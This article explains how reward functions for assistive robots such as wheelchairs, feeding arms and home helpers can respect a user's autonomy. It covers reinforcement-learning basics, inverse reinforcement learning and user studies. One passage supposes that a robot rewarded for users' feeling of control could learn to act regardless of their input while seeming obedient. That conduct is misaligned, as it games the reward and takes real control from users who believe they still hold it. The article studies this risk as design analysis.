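# Reward functions for assistive robots that preserve human autonomy

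## What does it mean to reward an assistive robot for respecting a person's autonomy?

Assistive robots, such as wheelchair-mounted arms, feeding robots and home helpers, help people carry out their own activities. One common way to determine what such a robot does is to give it a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Training then shapes the robot's behaviour to make the long-run total of those numbers large, so the help a person gets depends on what the rule rewards. For example, a feeding robot rewarded for each spoonful will keep offering food to someone who has had enough.

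"Autonomy" means different things to roboticists and to the people robots help. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its surroundings and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators. A person's autonomy is the ability to set their own goals and act on them. Increasing a robot's autonomy can reduce the person's, because a robot that needs no guidance can finish a task before the person has had any part in it.

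### A room with four doors

Suppose a wheelchair user is in a room with four doors that only the robot can open. Door A is too narrow for the chair, door B leads to the kitchen, and doors C and D both lead to the garden. The person wants to go to the garden, but the robot has no record of that. This example is adapted from an illustration in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which has no wheelchair and in which the robot guesses that the person wants door B when the goal is behind door C.

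Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system through rewards, describes such a scene in a few terms. A *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next. Here it consists of where the chair is (room, kitchen or garden) and which doors are open. Four doors can be open or shut in 16 combinations, so with three places for the chair there are 48 states, not counting the robot's position. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state: open a door, shut one, push the chair or wait. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the model is a Markov decision process. Because chance can also affect the result, as when a door jams, Gammelli and colleagues judge a policy by its average result.

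The model has to include the person's actions as well as the robot's. Du and colleagues treat the person's movements as part of how the world changes after each robot action. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead gives the person a set of actions and a policy separate from the robot's.

Now suppose that arrival in the garden earns 10 and everything else earns 0. The robot opens one door per step, and the chair passes through an open door in the step after. A *discount factor*, written γ and usually set between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that comes t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value. If Rₜ is the reward at step t, the total that training makes large is

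R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that opens C at step 0 lets the person into the garden at step 1, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A robot that tries B first gets 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. One that watches the person for three steps before opening C gets 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. The *horizon* is the number of steps counted in the total. With a horizon of four steps, numbered 0 to 3, the robot that watches first gets nothing, because the person doesn't reach the garden until step 4. Together, the discount factor and the horizon determine how much reward a robot loses the longer it watches a person before acting.

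### Why "reach the goal quickly" is an incomplete reward

The calculation above assumed that the person wants the garden, but the robot cannot be sure of this. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance to the kitchen and 30% to the garden, that arrival at the wanted place earns 10, and that the horizon is two steps, which leaves time to open only one door. Opening B has an expected reward of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, and opening C has 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. The best policy is therefore to open B, which leaves a person who wants the garden in front of a shut door. Over a longer horizon, the robot could open C next, and the wrong guess would delay the person by only one step. The harm would be far greater if the garden were missing from the robot's list of candidate goals, which is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the robot's model and the truth.

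Even if a robot knows a person's goal perfectly, rewarding it only for reaching that goal does not protect the person's autonomy. Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects so that the person can make the journey themselves, or it could carry them. In the room with four doors, the robot could likewise open door C or push the chair through it. A reward that depends only on where the chair ends up is the same for both. A time penalty makes matters worse. Suppose arrival earns 10 and each step subtracts 1, with no discount. If the person needs six steps to steer out of the door and the robot needs four to push them, steering earns 4 and pushing earns 6, so training produces a robot that pushes.

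A designer could fix this by adding a penalty of 3 for a push, which lowers the value of pushing to 3 and makes steering the better policy. But the size of that penalty is arbitrary. Someone exhausted at the end of the day may want the push, and someone else may find it intolerable at any speed. To choose the number, the designer has to decide what the robot is supposed to protect.

### Three things that "preserving autonomy" can mean

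Asking a robot to preserve a person's autonomy may mean asking it to serve the goal the person actually has, to keep other goals reachable in case the person changes their mind or the robot has guessed wrong, or to let the person remain the one who acts. A robot that opens B and C and then stands back does all three for the wheelchair user. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because the chair does not fit through A, and D leads to the same garden as C. Other robots would meet one of these demands but fail another.

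A robot can help a person reach a goal while closing off other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* discusses John Locke's example of a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with a person he has longed to see. When he wakes, he stays willingly, but on Locke's account he is not free to leave. A robot that opens door C for someone going to the garden and bolts door B puts that person in much the same position. A robot can also add options without helping with the goal. If it opens B and C while the person is trying to reach a book on a high shelf, the person has more places to go but still can't reach the book.

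In *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, a lecture in political philosophy, Pettit (2009) contrasts Thomas Hobbes's view of freedom with Isaiah Berlin's. For Hobbes, a choice is free if the door a person pushes is open. Berlin wanted every relevant door open, including the ones nobody pushes, because otherwise a prisoner could become free just by ceasing to want to leave. Suppose a robot would block 90% of attempts to reach the kitchen and 5% of attempts to reach the garden. For someone who always picks the garden, only the 5% matters on the Hobbesian view, while Berlin would also count the 90%. A robot rewarded for how often people get what they end up wanting is using the Hobbesian measure, and it could increase its reward by keeping the kitchen shut until the person stops asking.

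Pettit goes further than Berlin. *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) defends freedom as nondomination, which requires that nobody have the power to close a person's doors. If the doors stay open only because a powerful doorkeeper is in a good mood, the person still depends on that mood. The assistive robot in the example is a doorkeeper under any reward function. A reward can govern how the robot uses its power over the doors, while a handle within the person's reach would remove that power.

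A robot can also serve a person's goal without leaving the person as the one who acts. If the robot pushes the wheelchair into the garden, the person gets exactly what they wanted but has done nothing. Philosophers of action draw the same distinction between raising one's arm and having someone else push it up. The reverse can happen too, as when a person steers unaided through door B because no other door is open and ends up somewhere they didn't want to go.

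Respecting a person's autonomy can mean keeping their options open or letting them act for themselves. A robot that drives a person's wheelchair anywhere they ask keeps every destination available, but the person never steers. If the robot instead clears the way to a single destination and steps aside, the person does all the steering but has only one place to go. Some definitions combine the two ideas. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) defines agency as being able to act on one's beliefs and values, which it says implies having meaningful options. It also derives a design rule from this idea, that a robot should never physically force a user into something they do not wish to do.

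Research on the care of older people suggests that whether someone loses autonomy when a robot carries them at their request depends on which part of autonomy matters most. *Living with Uncertainty*, a study of how older people make decisions, uses a division of autonomy into self-determination, freedom, desire fulfilment and independence. It treats self-determination, meaning decisions in line with one's own will, as the most central, and uses independence to describe how people carry out their decisions. By that ranking, someone who decides to go to the garden and tells the robot to push them there has kept the more important part of their autonomy. *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* gives execution more weight, since it includes in autonomy both making a decision and carrying it out, along with the power to decline or withdraw.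 On either view, a robot fails to respect a person's autonomy if it pushes them without being asked or continues after they object.

### A model of imperfect choice

A robot that is to learn anything from what people do needs a model of how their goals lead to their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, calls the Boltzmann-rational model the standard one. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general version, which for simple options comes to

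P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, r(c) is what that option is worth to them, and the sum runs over every option c′ they could have picked. The parameter β sets how consistently they pick options that are worth more to them.

Suppose doors B and C are open, and the garden is worth 2 to the person and the kitchen 1. With β = 0, the person picks at random and chooses the garden 50% of the time. This rises to 73% with β = 1 and 95% with β = 3, and approaches 100% as β grows without limit. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so values of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person cares little about the outcome or cares a lot but chooses carelessly.

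The formula also depends on what the robot counts as an option. If door D is open too and the robot treats the doors as the options, then with β = 1 the predicted chance that the person goes to the garden rises from 73% to 84%, even though D leads nowhere new. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that a robot that has to assume the set of options, instead of observing it, may assume the wrong set and draw worse conclusions about the reward.

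The model also fits some disabilities poorly because it assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. A tremor may push the joystick left one time in ten, regardless of what is there. If the kitchen is on the left, a robot that applies the formula literally may infer a slight desire to go there. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the model is useful but argues for richer accounts of how people fall short of their own aims. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the formula but varies β according to how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

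### Measuring influence in bits

Some reward functions put a number on how much a person's actions matter, and for that they borrow two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none.

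*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result. If the calls are always right, each one gives 1 bit of information about the coin. If one call in ten is wrong, whichever way the coin fell, each gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and if the calls are random, they give none.

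In the wheelchair example, suppose B and C are both open and the person is equally likely to steer towards either. If the chair obeys the joystick, the person's action carries 1 bit of information about where the chair ends up. If the robot pushes the chair into the garden whatever the joystick does, the action carries 0 bits, even when the person wanted to go to the garden. Mutual information therefore measures the person's influence over where the chair goes, which a reward for reaching the goal does not. One limitation is that the action still carries 1 bit if the joystick is wired backwards, so that left always means right.

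### Three ways to define the reward

Three families of methods try to supply the reward function that the designer of the door-opening robot could not write down. Goal inference uses a person's actions to estimate which of a set of candidate goals they are pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning is more general and estimates the whole reward function that would explain those actions. Preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better, and related methods learn from ratings or from physical corrections, such as a shove against the robot's arm. Empowerment-based methods reward the robot for the person's own ability to affect the world, without reference to a goal. *Empowerment* (2013), by Salge, Glackin and Polani, introduces this idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they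 have no bottle to open.

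## How much control do people want to keep when a robot helps them?

The penalty of 3 that stopped the wheelchair robot from pushing was an invented number. Researchers can look for a better one by asking people how much control they want, or by letting them choose and observing what they choose. Much of this research concerns *shared autonomy*, in which the robot combines the person's command with its own. Along with task performance and effort, researchers often measure the person's *sense of agency*, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens.

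### A dial for the robot's share of control

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a joystick to steer a seven-joint robot arm towards objects. The robot's share of control ran from 0, where the arm went wherever the joystick pointed, to 1, where it went straight towards the object. The share affected only the arm's direction. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, so even at 1 they could stop it by letting go. The robot was also given the target object, so it didn't have to infer it.

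In the first part of the experiment, participants reached for a small can of tomato paste while the researchers set the robot's share without revealing it. Participants then rated four statements on a five-point scale, including one that the arm had moved as if obeying their will. Ratings fell as the robot's share rose, most steeply in the middle of the range. They did not differ significantly between shares of 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1.

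The arm took shorter paths when the robot had a larger share of control. Across 120 rated grasps, path length and sense of agency had a correlation of 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control on longer, less efficient paths. Collier and colleagues see a possible trade-off between performance and agency. But the correlation pools grasps at all five shares. Since a larger robot share both shortens the path and weakens the feeling of control, the two would be correlated even if nobody minded an efficient path. Some grasps at high shares came close to the shortest path and still scored above neutral for agency. The drop in ratings at larger shares is harder to explain away, because people felt less in control even though the robot was right about the goal every time.

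In the second part, participants set the robot's share of the steering with a dial they could turn at any time. Each made eight grasps, four of a thin water bottle and four of a golf ball on a tee, and the researchers told them that speed did not matter. The average share was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials. It was around 1 (full robot steering) in 20.3% and 0 (no robot steering) in 4.7%. Every trial began with the dial at 0.5, so many people may simply have left it there, as Collier and colleagues acknowledge. The extremes are more informative because participants had to turn the dial to reach them. They chose full robot steering about four times as often as none, although it had given them a much weaker sense of agency than steering by themselves. Perhaps they cared little about feeling in control during a laboratory task, or perhaps being able to stop the arm gave them enough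 control.

People changed the share of control by a noticeable amount during the grasp in only 15.6% of trials. Collier and colleagues suspect that working the dial while steering took too much attention. If so, letting people adjust how much help they get may make the task more demanding.

### The angle of disagreement

A robot cannot hand out a questionnaire in the middle of a grasp. Collier and colleagues therefore propose a substitute that it can compute as it moves, the angle between the person's command and the command the arm carries out. If u is the person's command and a is the executed one, the angle is

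θ = arctan2(|a × u|, a · u)

Suppose the person pushes left while the robot's command is forward, and the arm follows an average of the two, weighted by the robot's share of control. The arm's direction differs from the person's command by 18° at a share of 0.25, 45° at 0.5 and 90° at 1. If the robot's command is also left, the angle is 0° at every share.

The idea comes from the comparator model in cognitive science. In this model, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and feel less agency when they notice a mismatch. In the experiment, participants tended to rate their agency below neutral when the average angle was large.

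If the reward only penalized the angle of disagreement, the robot would do best by copying the joystick exactly, which gives the person no help. A designer could add a reward for finishing the task, but would then have to choose how many degrees of disagreement a faster grasp is worth, and that number is as arbitrary as the penalty for pushing. Penalizing the angle also assumes that the command matches the person's intention. If a tremor knocks the joystick to the left, an arm that follows it scores a perfect 0°, while one that corrects the slip scores badly. Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities may experience agency differently, so the results may not apply to the people most likely to use such an arm.

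### Who is in charge of a home robot

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine owning a wheeled home robot and to rate, from 1 to 5, how much agency they would feel with each of four versions. The first acted by itself on the manufacturer's program, and the second acted by itself after learning from the owner's demonstrations. A hired professional drove the third by remote control, and the owner drove the fourth.

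The researchers' statistical model predicts a rating of 3.4 for a robot that the owner drives, 2.5 for one that the owner teaches, 1.5 for one that runs the manufacturer's program and 1.4 for one that a stranger drives. The rating is thus 2 points lower when a stranger drives the robot instead of the owner, but only 0.9 lower when the robot acts by itself on the owner's teaching. Lack of trust accounts for much of the 2-point drop, since the predicted rating rises from 1.4 to 2.6 for someone who trusted the stranger hired to operate the robot. These people seem to have minded a robot acting by itself less than they minded somebody else deciding what it did. This is close to Pettit's concern that a doorkeeper's power over the doors is a problem even when the doors are open.

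People's preferences also depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they favoured the two robots that act by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching their own medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they would drive first and the manufacturer's robot last. Their preferences for feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother fell between these extremes. For the board games, some people preferred even a hired stranger to a machine, because the mother might feel less lonely with a human at the other end.

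All 21 participants were between 18 and 34, 18 of them were women, and nearly all had some college education. They had little experience with robots and answered after watching a 90-second video and reading descriptions. Some worried that they would drive the robot badly, but nobody had to steer one to the medicine cabinet while sick in bed. The survey is good evidence that risk changes how much control people want, but weaker evidence of how much control they would take if it took effort.

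### Users with mobility impairments

Controlling a robot arm takes considerable effort for people who cannot grasp objects themselves. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group controlled the gripper's position and tilt manually. The other clicked on an object on a screen, and the robot fetched it. By the end, both groups took about as long to finish a task. Clicking took significantly less effort, but users were not correspondingly more satisfied.

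The scores appear in an earlier report on the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010). On a scale from −3 to +3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. This is weak evidence that people prefer control to ease. The standard deviation in the automatic group was 0.67, more than three times the gap between the averages, and that group scored higher on the self-esteem part of the scale. Each person was also randomly assigned to a single mode, so nobody could compare the two.

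In the same report, people in the automatic group who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.30). With so few people these figures are rough, but they suggest that users mind their own clumsiness less than the robot's. A reward function that applies the same penalty to every wasted movement, whoever made it, would not capture this difference. In exit interviews, users said they could benefit from the automation but liked being in charge.

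In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, tuned a robot arm's assistance for themselves. All of them settled on a setting, but according to Collier and colleagues, the settings they chose did not give the best performance, even though they had tried the one that did.

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, reports a study in which ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from a robot's fork in a laboratory and eight more watched videos of it. In the version with the least robot autonomy, the user chose how the fork pierced the fruit, and how and when it approached the mouth. The other versions each automated one of these decisions, and some trials included planned robot errors. Ratings did not differ significantly between versions,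 though a test with ten people could easily miss a real difference. Users with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort, possibly because users with less severe impairments expected more of the robot.

Even in the version with the least autonomy, the arm planned and made its own movements. One participant, who had access to an arm with no automation, said that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth with it took about 45 minutes. Trials in the study took a minute and a half on average.

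One user with quadriplegia wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. The same person said, "Every little thing that I can do on my own is very important," and called feeding a huge thing. For this person, eating independently did not require steering the fork. This fits the view from care research that making decisions in line with one's own will matters more to autonomy than carrying them out. Another user preferred the automatic mode until the robot failed to pick something up, and then he wanted it to ask him what to do next.

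### Robots in people's homes

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested a feeding robot outside the laboratory. Five people with motor impairments, and a man with quadriplegia who had helped design the system, each used it for a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Overall, they rated it above caregivers for control over their next bite and for independence, even though a bite typically took between one and two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

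The man who had helped with the design then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. In some lighting it could not reliably detect his face, and he didn't want it moving near his eyes if it might have the position wrong, so he steered the fork to his mouth himself. This took many commands until he worked out a new resting position for the arm, from which he could do it with a single button press. But he didn't want to control everything, and said "Totally automate that" when the researchers discussed letting him customise the robot's model of the objects around it.

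He enjoyed using the robot at dinner but less so at breakfast, when he felt he should be working. He also expected his caregivers to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long, and he thought that was reasonable. He was not a typical user, since he co-authored the paper, and researchers set up the robot and stayed for every meal. Still, the ten meals showed that the same person can want different amounts of control from one meal to the next, which one-off ratings cannot show.

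A more recent experiment, mostly with non-disabled people, found stronger support for assistance. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined a person's commands with those of a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Fourteen non-disabled people tried it in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm. On the real arm, the model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts and people alone in 34.5%. Success rose to 77.4% when the robot acted by itself but gave the person full control whenever they touched the controls. Six of the 13 liked this version best, and none preferred unaided control. In simulation, a version that always split control equally was no less work than unaided control, probably because one task required people to keep pushing against the robot.

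Zhou and colleagues also tested the system at home with an experienced robot user who has quadriplegia. With assistance, this person succeeded at least as often as without it and finished sooner. However, one person cannot represent all disabled users, and success and speed are not enough to determine which way of working someone would choose. Kim and colleagues found that users were no more satisfied with the mode that took less effort.

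Some home systems let the user decide when help begins. In a twelve-day trial reported in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a man with no hand movement drove a mobile robot around his home using a pair of sleeves that pick up faint muscle signals in the forearms. When he wanted the robot to line itself up with an object, he asked aloud and named the object. The trial shows that someone with very limited movement can decide when a robot helps, but it was not designed to test whether he would have preferred more or less automation.

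In other homes, the robot starts the interaction. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a research pilot in New Hampshire with Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia, and his wife Brenda. The robot rolls into the living room, asks Brian whether he wants to exercise and waits for a yes or no. It also nudges him to eat lunch and drink water. He can refuse, but the question doesn't help him suggest something else. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？*, adds that the robot follows a written care routine and that Brenda, who used to rely on deliveries, can now go out for groceries. A reward function that counted only Brian's options would miss Brenda's gain in freedom, which may be the largest in that home.

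### Feeling in control and being in control

Most of these studies measure feelings, and people can feel in control when they are not. Collier and colleagues cite several experiments in which automation strengthened the sense of agency. In one of them, people took credit for improvements that came from the assistance, even when they knew they were being assisted.

Suppose the wheelchair robot predicts that its user wants to go to the garden and drives there just as the user pushes the joystick that way. The user feels in full control, and the angle of disagreement is 0°. But if the robot would have gone there whatever the joystick did, the user's influence was 0 bits. The user will discover this only when they want to go to the kitchen instead. A robot rewarded for making people feel in control could learn to behave this way, because predicting people well is enough to keep them satisfied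 most of the time.

People can also feel less control than they have. Someone who teaches a robot a routine has a great deal of influence over what it does, but exercises it in advance. The people Yang and Patel surveyed expected to feel less agency with that robot than with one they drove. *Control Without Control* (2026) offers guidelines for keeping users' sense of control when a robot decides for itself when and how to act. To know whether such a design preserves actual control as well as the feeling of it, researchers would also have to test whether the robot's behavior changes when the user wants something different.

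### What a reward function would have to represent

No single setting for the robot's share of control would have suited all these people, or even one of them all day. A reward function could instead value each decision separately. Let wᵢ be how much a person values making decision i themselves, and cᵢ the effort it takes them. The robot should leave the decision to the person if wᵢ is greater than cᵢ, and otherwise make it for them.

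Suppose someone controls a feeding robot by sipping and puffing on a tube, and each choice takes 2 points of effort. Choosing the food is worth 6 points to them, choosing the speed 4 and choosing the angle of the fork 1. If the robot asks about all three, the total is 11 − 6 = 5. If it asks about the food and speed and picks the angle itself, the total is 10 − 4 = 6. With a voice interface that lowers the effort to 0.5 points per choice, asking about all three becomes best, at 11 − 1.5 = 9.5.

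Designers often divide decisions between the person and the robot in advance. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the usual arrangement in assistive devices, where the person chooses the goal and keeps final authority while the machine handles stability, obstacles and fine movement. A designer following that scheme might well let the machine set the speed, but the feeding robot user who was keenest to delegate wanted to control only the speed.

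The values also change with the situation. Checking a snack for allergens matters more than choosing which plant to water first, and making any decision takes more effort when a person is tired. A robot that only watches what people choose learns whether wᵢ is greater than cᵢ, but not why. Someone who lets the robot pick the fork angle may not care about it, or may care but find the interface exhausting. In the second case, a better interface would help them more than a robot that decides for them.

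These values shift, and the robot will sometimes estimate them wrongly, so people need an easy way to take back any decision the robot has taken over. To protect this ability, a reward function has to measure whether the person's actions would change what the robot does, because ratings of how much control people feel would not reveal that they had lost it.

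## Can a robot work out what a person wants by watching them?

A feeding robot that asked about every decision would exhaust the person it serves, so many assistive robots infer what people want by watching what they do. This works well if the person's goal is among those the robot considers and the robot's model of human error roughly matches the mistakes the person makes. Otherwise, the robot can become confident in a wrong answer and so take control away from the person.

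### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are records of the states a person passed through and the actions they took. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms for recovering a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal.

Estimating a separate reward for every state would take far more demonstrations than most people have patience for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features. For a whole path τ, it is

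R(τ) = w₁ · f₁(τ) + w₂ · f₂(τ) + …

Each feature f measures something about the path, such as its length, and each weight w represents how much the person likes or dislikes that feature. The designer chooses the features, and the robot has to find the weights.

Suppose a person steers a robot arm that is carrying a cup of tea across a desk. The direct route is 1 metre long and passes over a laptop. The way round is 2 metres long and avoids it. In ten demonstrations, the person goes round nine times and over the laptop once, so no reward makes all ten the single best choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for such variation by giving every path a probability. When each action has a certain result, it is

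P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

where the sum runs over all possible paths τ′. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, applied to whole paths instead of single choices. For tasks in which chance affects the result, researchers use a variant called maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described as the most popular form of IRL at the time.

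The robot then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. With N demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N, it maximises the log-likelihood

L(w) = Σ R(τᵢ) − N · log Σ exp(R(τ′))

The likelihood of the demonstrations is highest when the model's average for every feature equals the average in the demonstrations. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that the person will pass over the laptop half the time and travel 1.5 metres on average. In the demonstrations, the figures are 10% and 1.9 metres. Weights of −1 per metre and −3.2 for passing over the laptop reproduce these figures. The direct route then has a reward of −4.2 and the route around the laptop has a reward of −2, and this difference of 2.2 gives the route around the laptop a probability of 90%.

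### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Other weights fit the ten trips equally well. The person might not care about length and give passing over the laptop a weight of −2.2. Or they might like long routes, with a weight of +2.2 per metre, and not care about the laptop. The three sets of weights only make different predictions once the laptop is put away. The original weights then predict that the person will take the direct route 73% of the time, the laptop-only weights 50%, and the long-route weights 10%. A robot that had settled on the long-route weights would still carry the tea the long way round after the laptop was gone.

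Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards that would make a given behaviour optimal. It always includes a constant reward, under which every action is as good as any other. A model of imperfect choice usually rules that one out, because someone with a constant reward would act at random. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a large family remains. Suppose the robot knows exactly how often the person takes each action a in each state s, written π(a|s). Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

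f(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

produces exactly that behaviour. Here λ sets how random the person's choices are, γ is the discount factor and E[v(s′)] is the average value of v in the next state. Since the choice of v is free, behaviour leaves one number undetermined for every state. In the room with four doors, that makes 48.

This ambiguity does little harm if a robot only has to copy someone. Abbeel and Ng show that their method can score nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own reward without recovering that reward. An assistive robot has a harder job because it can do things the person can't, such as lifting a heavy pan. It has never seen the person do these things, so it needs to know why the person acts as they do. Cao and colleagues prove that watching someone pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant.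 A few more trips across the desk without the laptop would distinguish between the three explanations, but a person who spends most of the day in one room gives the robot fewer chances to compare.

### Guessing the goal during a movement

In shared autonomy, the robot usually starts with a reward for each candidate goal, such as getting its hand to a particular cup, and only has to estimate which goal the person has at the moment. According to *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), earlier methods of this kind assume the robot knows the set of possible goals, how the person would act for each one, and how the robot's actions change the world.

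Suppose there are two cups on a table, one to the left and one to the right, and the robot starts with equal probabilities for both. A push of the joystick towards the cup the person wants is worth 1, a push away from it is worth 0, and β = 1. The Boltzmann-rational model then predicts that 73% of pushes will go towards the wanted cup and 27% away from it. Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(goal | pushes) = P(pushes | goal) · P(goal) / Σ P(pushes | goal′) · P(goal′)

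After one push to the left, the probability that the person wants the left cup is 73%. Each further push to the left multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so after three pushes the probability is 95%.

In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) guess which object a person wants from the continuous path of a real arm, by comparing how far out of the way the person would have gone for each object. Suppose one cup is 30 cm from where the hand started and another is 60 cm away. The hand has travelled 20 cm and is now 15 cm from the near cup and 41 cm from the far one. The whole trip would be 35 cm to the near cup, which is 5 cm longer than necessary, and 61 cm to the far cup, which is only 1 cm longer than necessary. The far cup is therefore the better guess, even though the hand is closer to the near one. In recordings of people reaching for the farther of two objects,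 this method picked the right object for significantly more of the path than a method that always chose the nearest.

Once the robot starts helping, it causes part of the arm's movement. If it treated the whole path as evidence of what the person wants, it could steer towards the left cup and then take that movement as further evidence for that cup. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoid this feedback by inferring the goal only from the person's commands.

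### Blending the two commands

The robot also has to decide how strongly to act on its guess. Dragan and Srinivasa describe many forms of assistance with a single rule:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

Here α is the robot's share of control, which people set with a dial in the experiment by Collier and colleagues. In most blending systems, the robot sets α and increases it when it is more confident. If α equals the probability of the most likely goal, then after three leftward pushes the robot's command gets 95% of the weight and the person's gets 5%.

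Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to guide a robot arm to objects by moving their own bodies. A timid form of assistance never took full control, while an aggressive one took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and those in which the robot guessed wrong took 30.1 seconds longer than those in which it guessed right. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate from these results that aggressive assistance saves time overall only if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time.

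On easy tasks, when the robot guessed correctly, some students preferred the timid version even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others moved along with the aggressive robot and didn't realise they had lost control, like the wheelchair user whose robot would have driven to the garden however the user moved the joystick. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that how much control the robot takes should depend on the particular user as well as on the robot's confidence.

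Javdani and colleagues' method helps the person without first settling on one goal. It weights the cost of each possible movement by the probability of each goal, so if both cups are ahead, the arm can move forward before it is clear which one the person wants. The method also penalises movements that differ from the person's command. Ten people with robotics experience finished faster and used the joystick less with this method than with blending. Yet their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the new method, which was not statistically significant with only ten people. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own, and people who preferred blending often pushed against the new method's movements. The robot's possible goals included every object they might want, so these people were probably objecting to how it moved, not where it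 was going.

Blending can also be unsafe. If a wheelchair user steers left of a pillar and the robot steers right of it, the average of the two commands drives the chair into the pillar. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) shows more generally that mixing two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting robots while they learn, still blends commands but gives the person's command more weight when the two diverge.

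### A goal missing from the list

Suppose the person in the two-cup example wants a third cup that isn't on the robot's list. It is on a high shelf to the left, so they push left three times to get under the shelf and then push up. Someone who wants the left cup is as likely to push up as someone who wants the right one, so the robot's confidence in the left cup stays at 95%. The arm keeps moving towards that cup, and the person's upward push counts for 5%. Only pushes to the right, away from the shelf, would lower the robot's confidence, and it would take three to bring it back to 50%.

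The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 100%, so one goal can get a high probability even when every listed goal explains the person's behaviour badly. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* with a simulated arm moving towards an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 100%, and a robot that set its share of control by that probability would have left the person with none.

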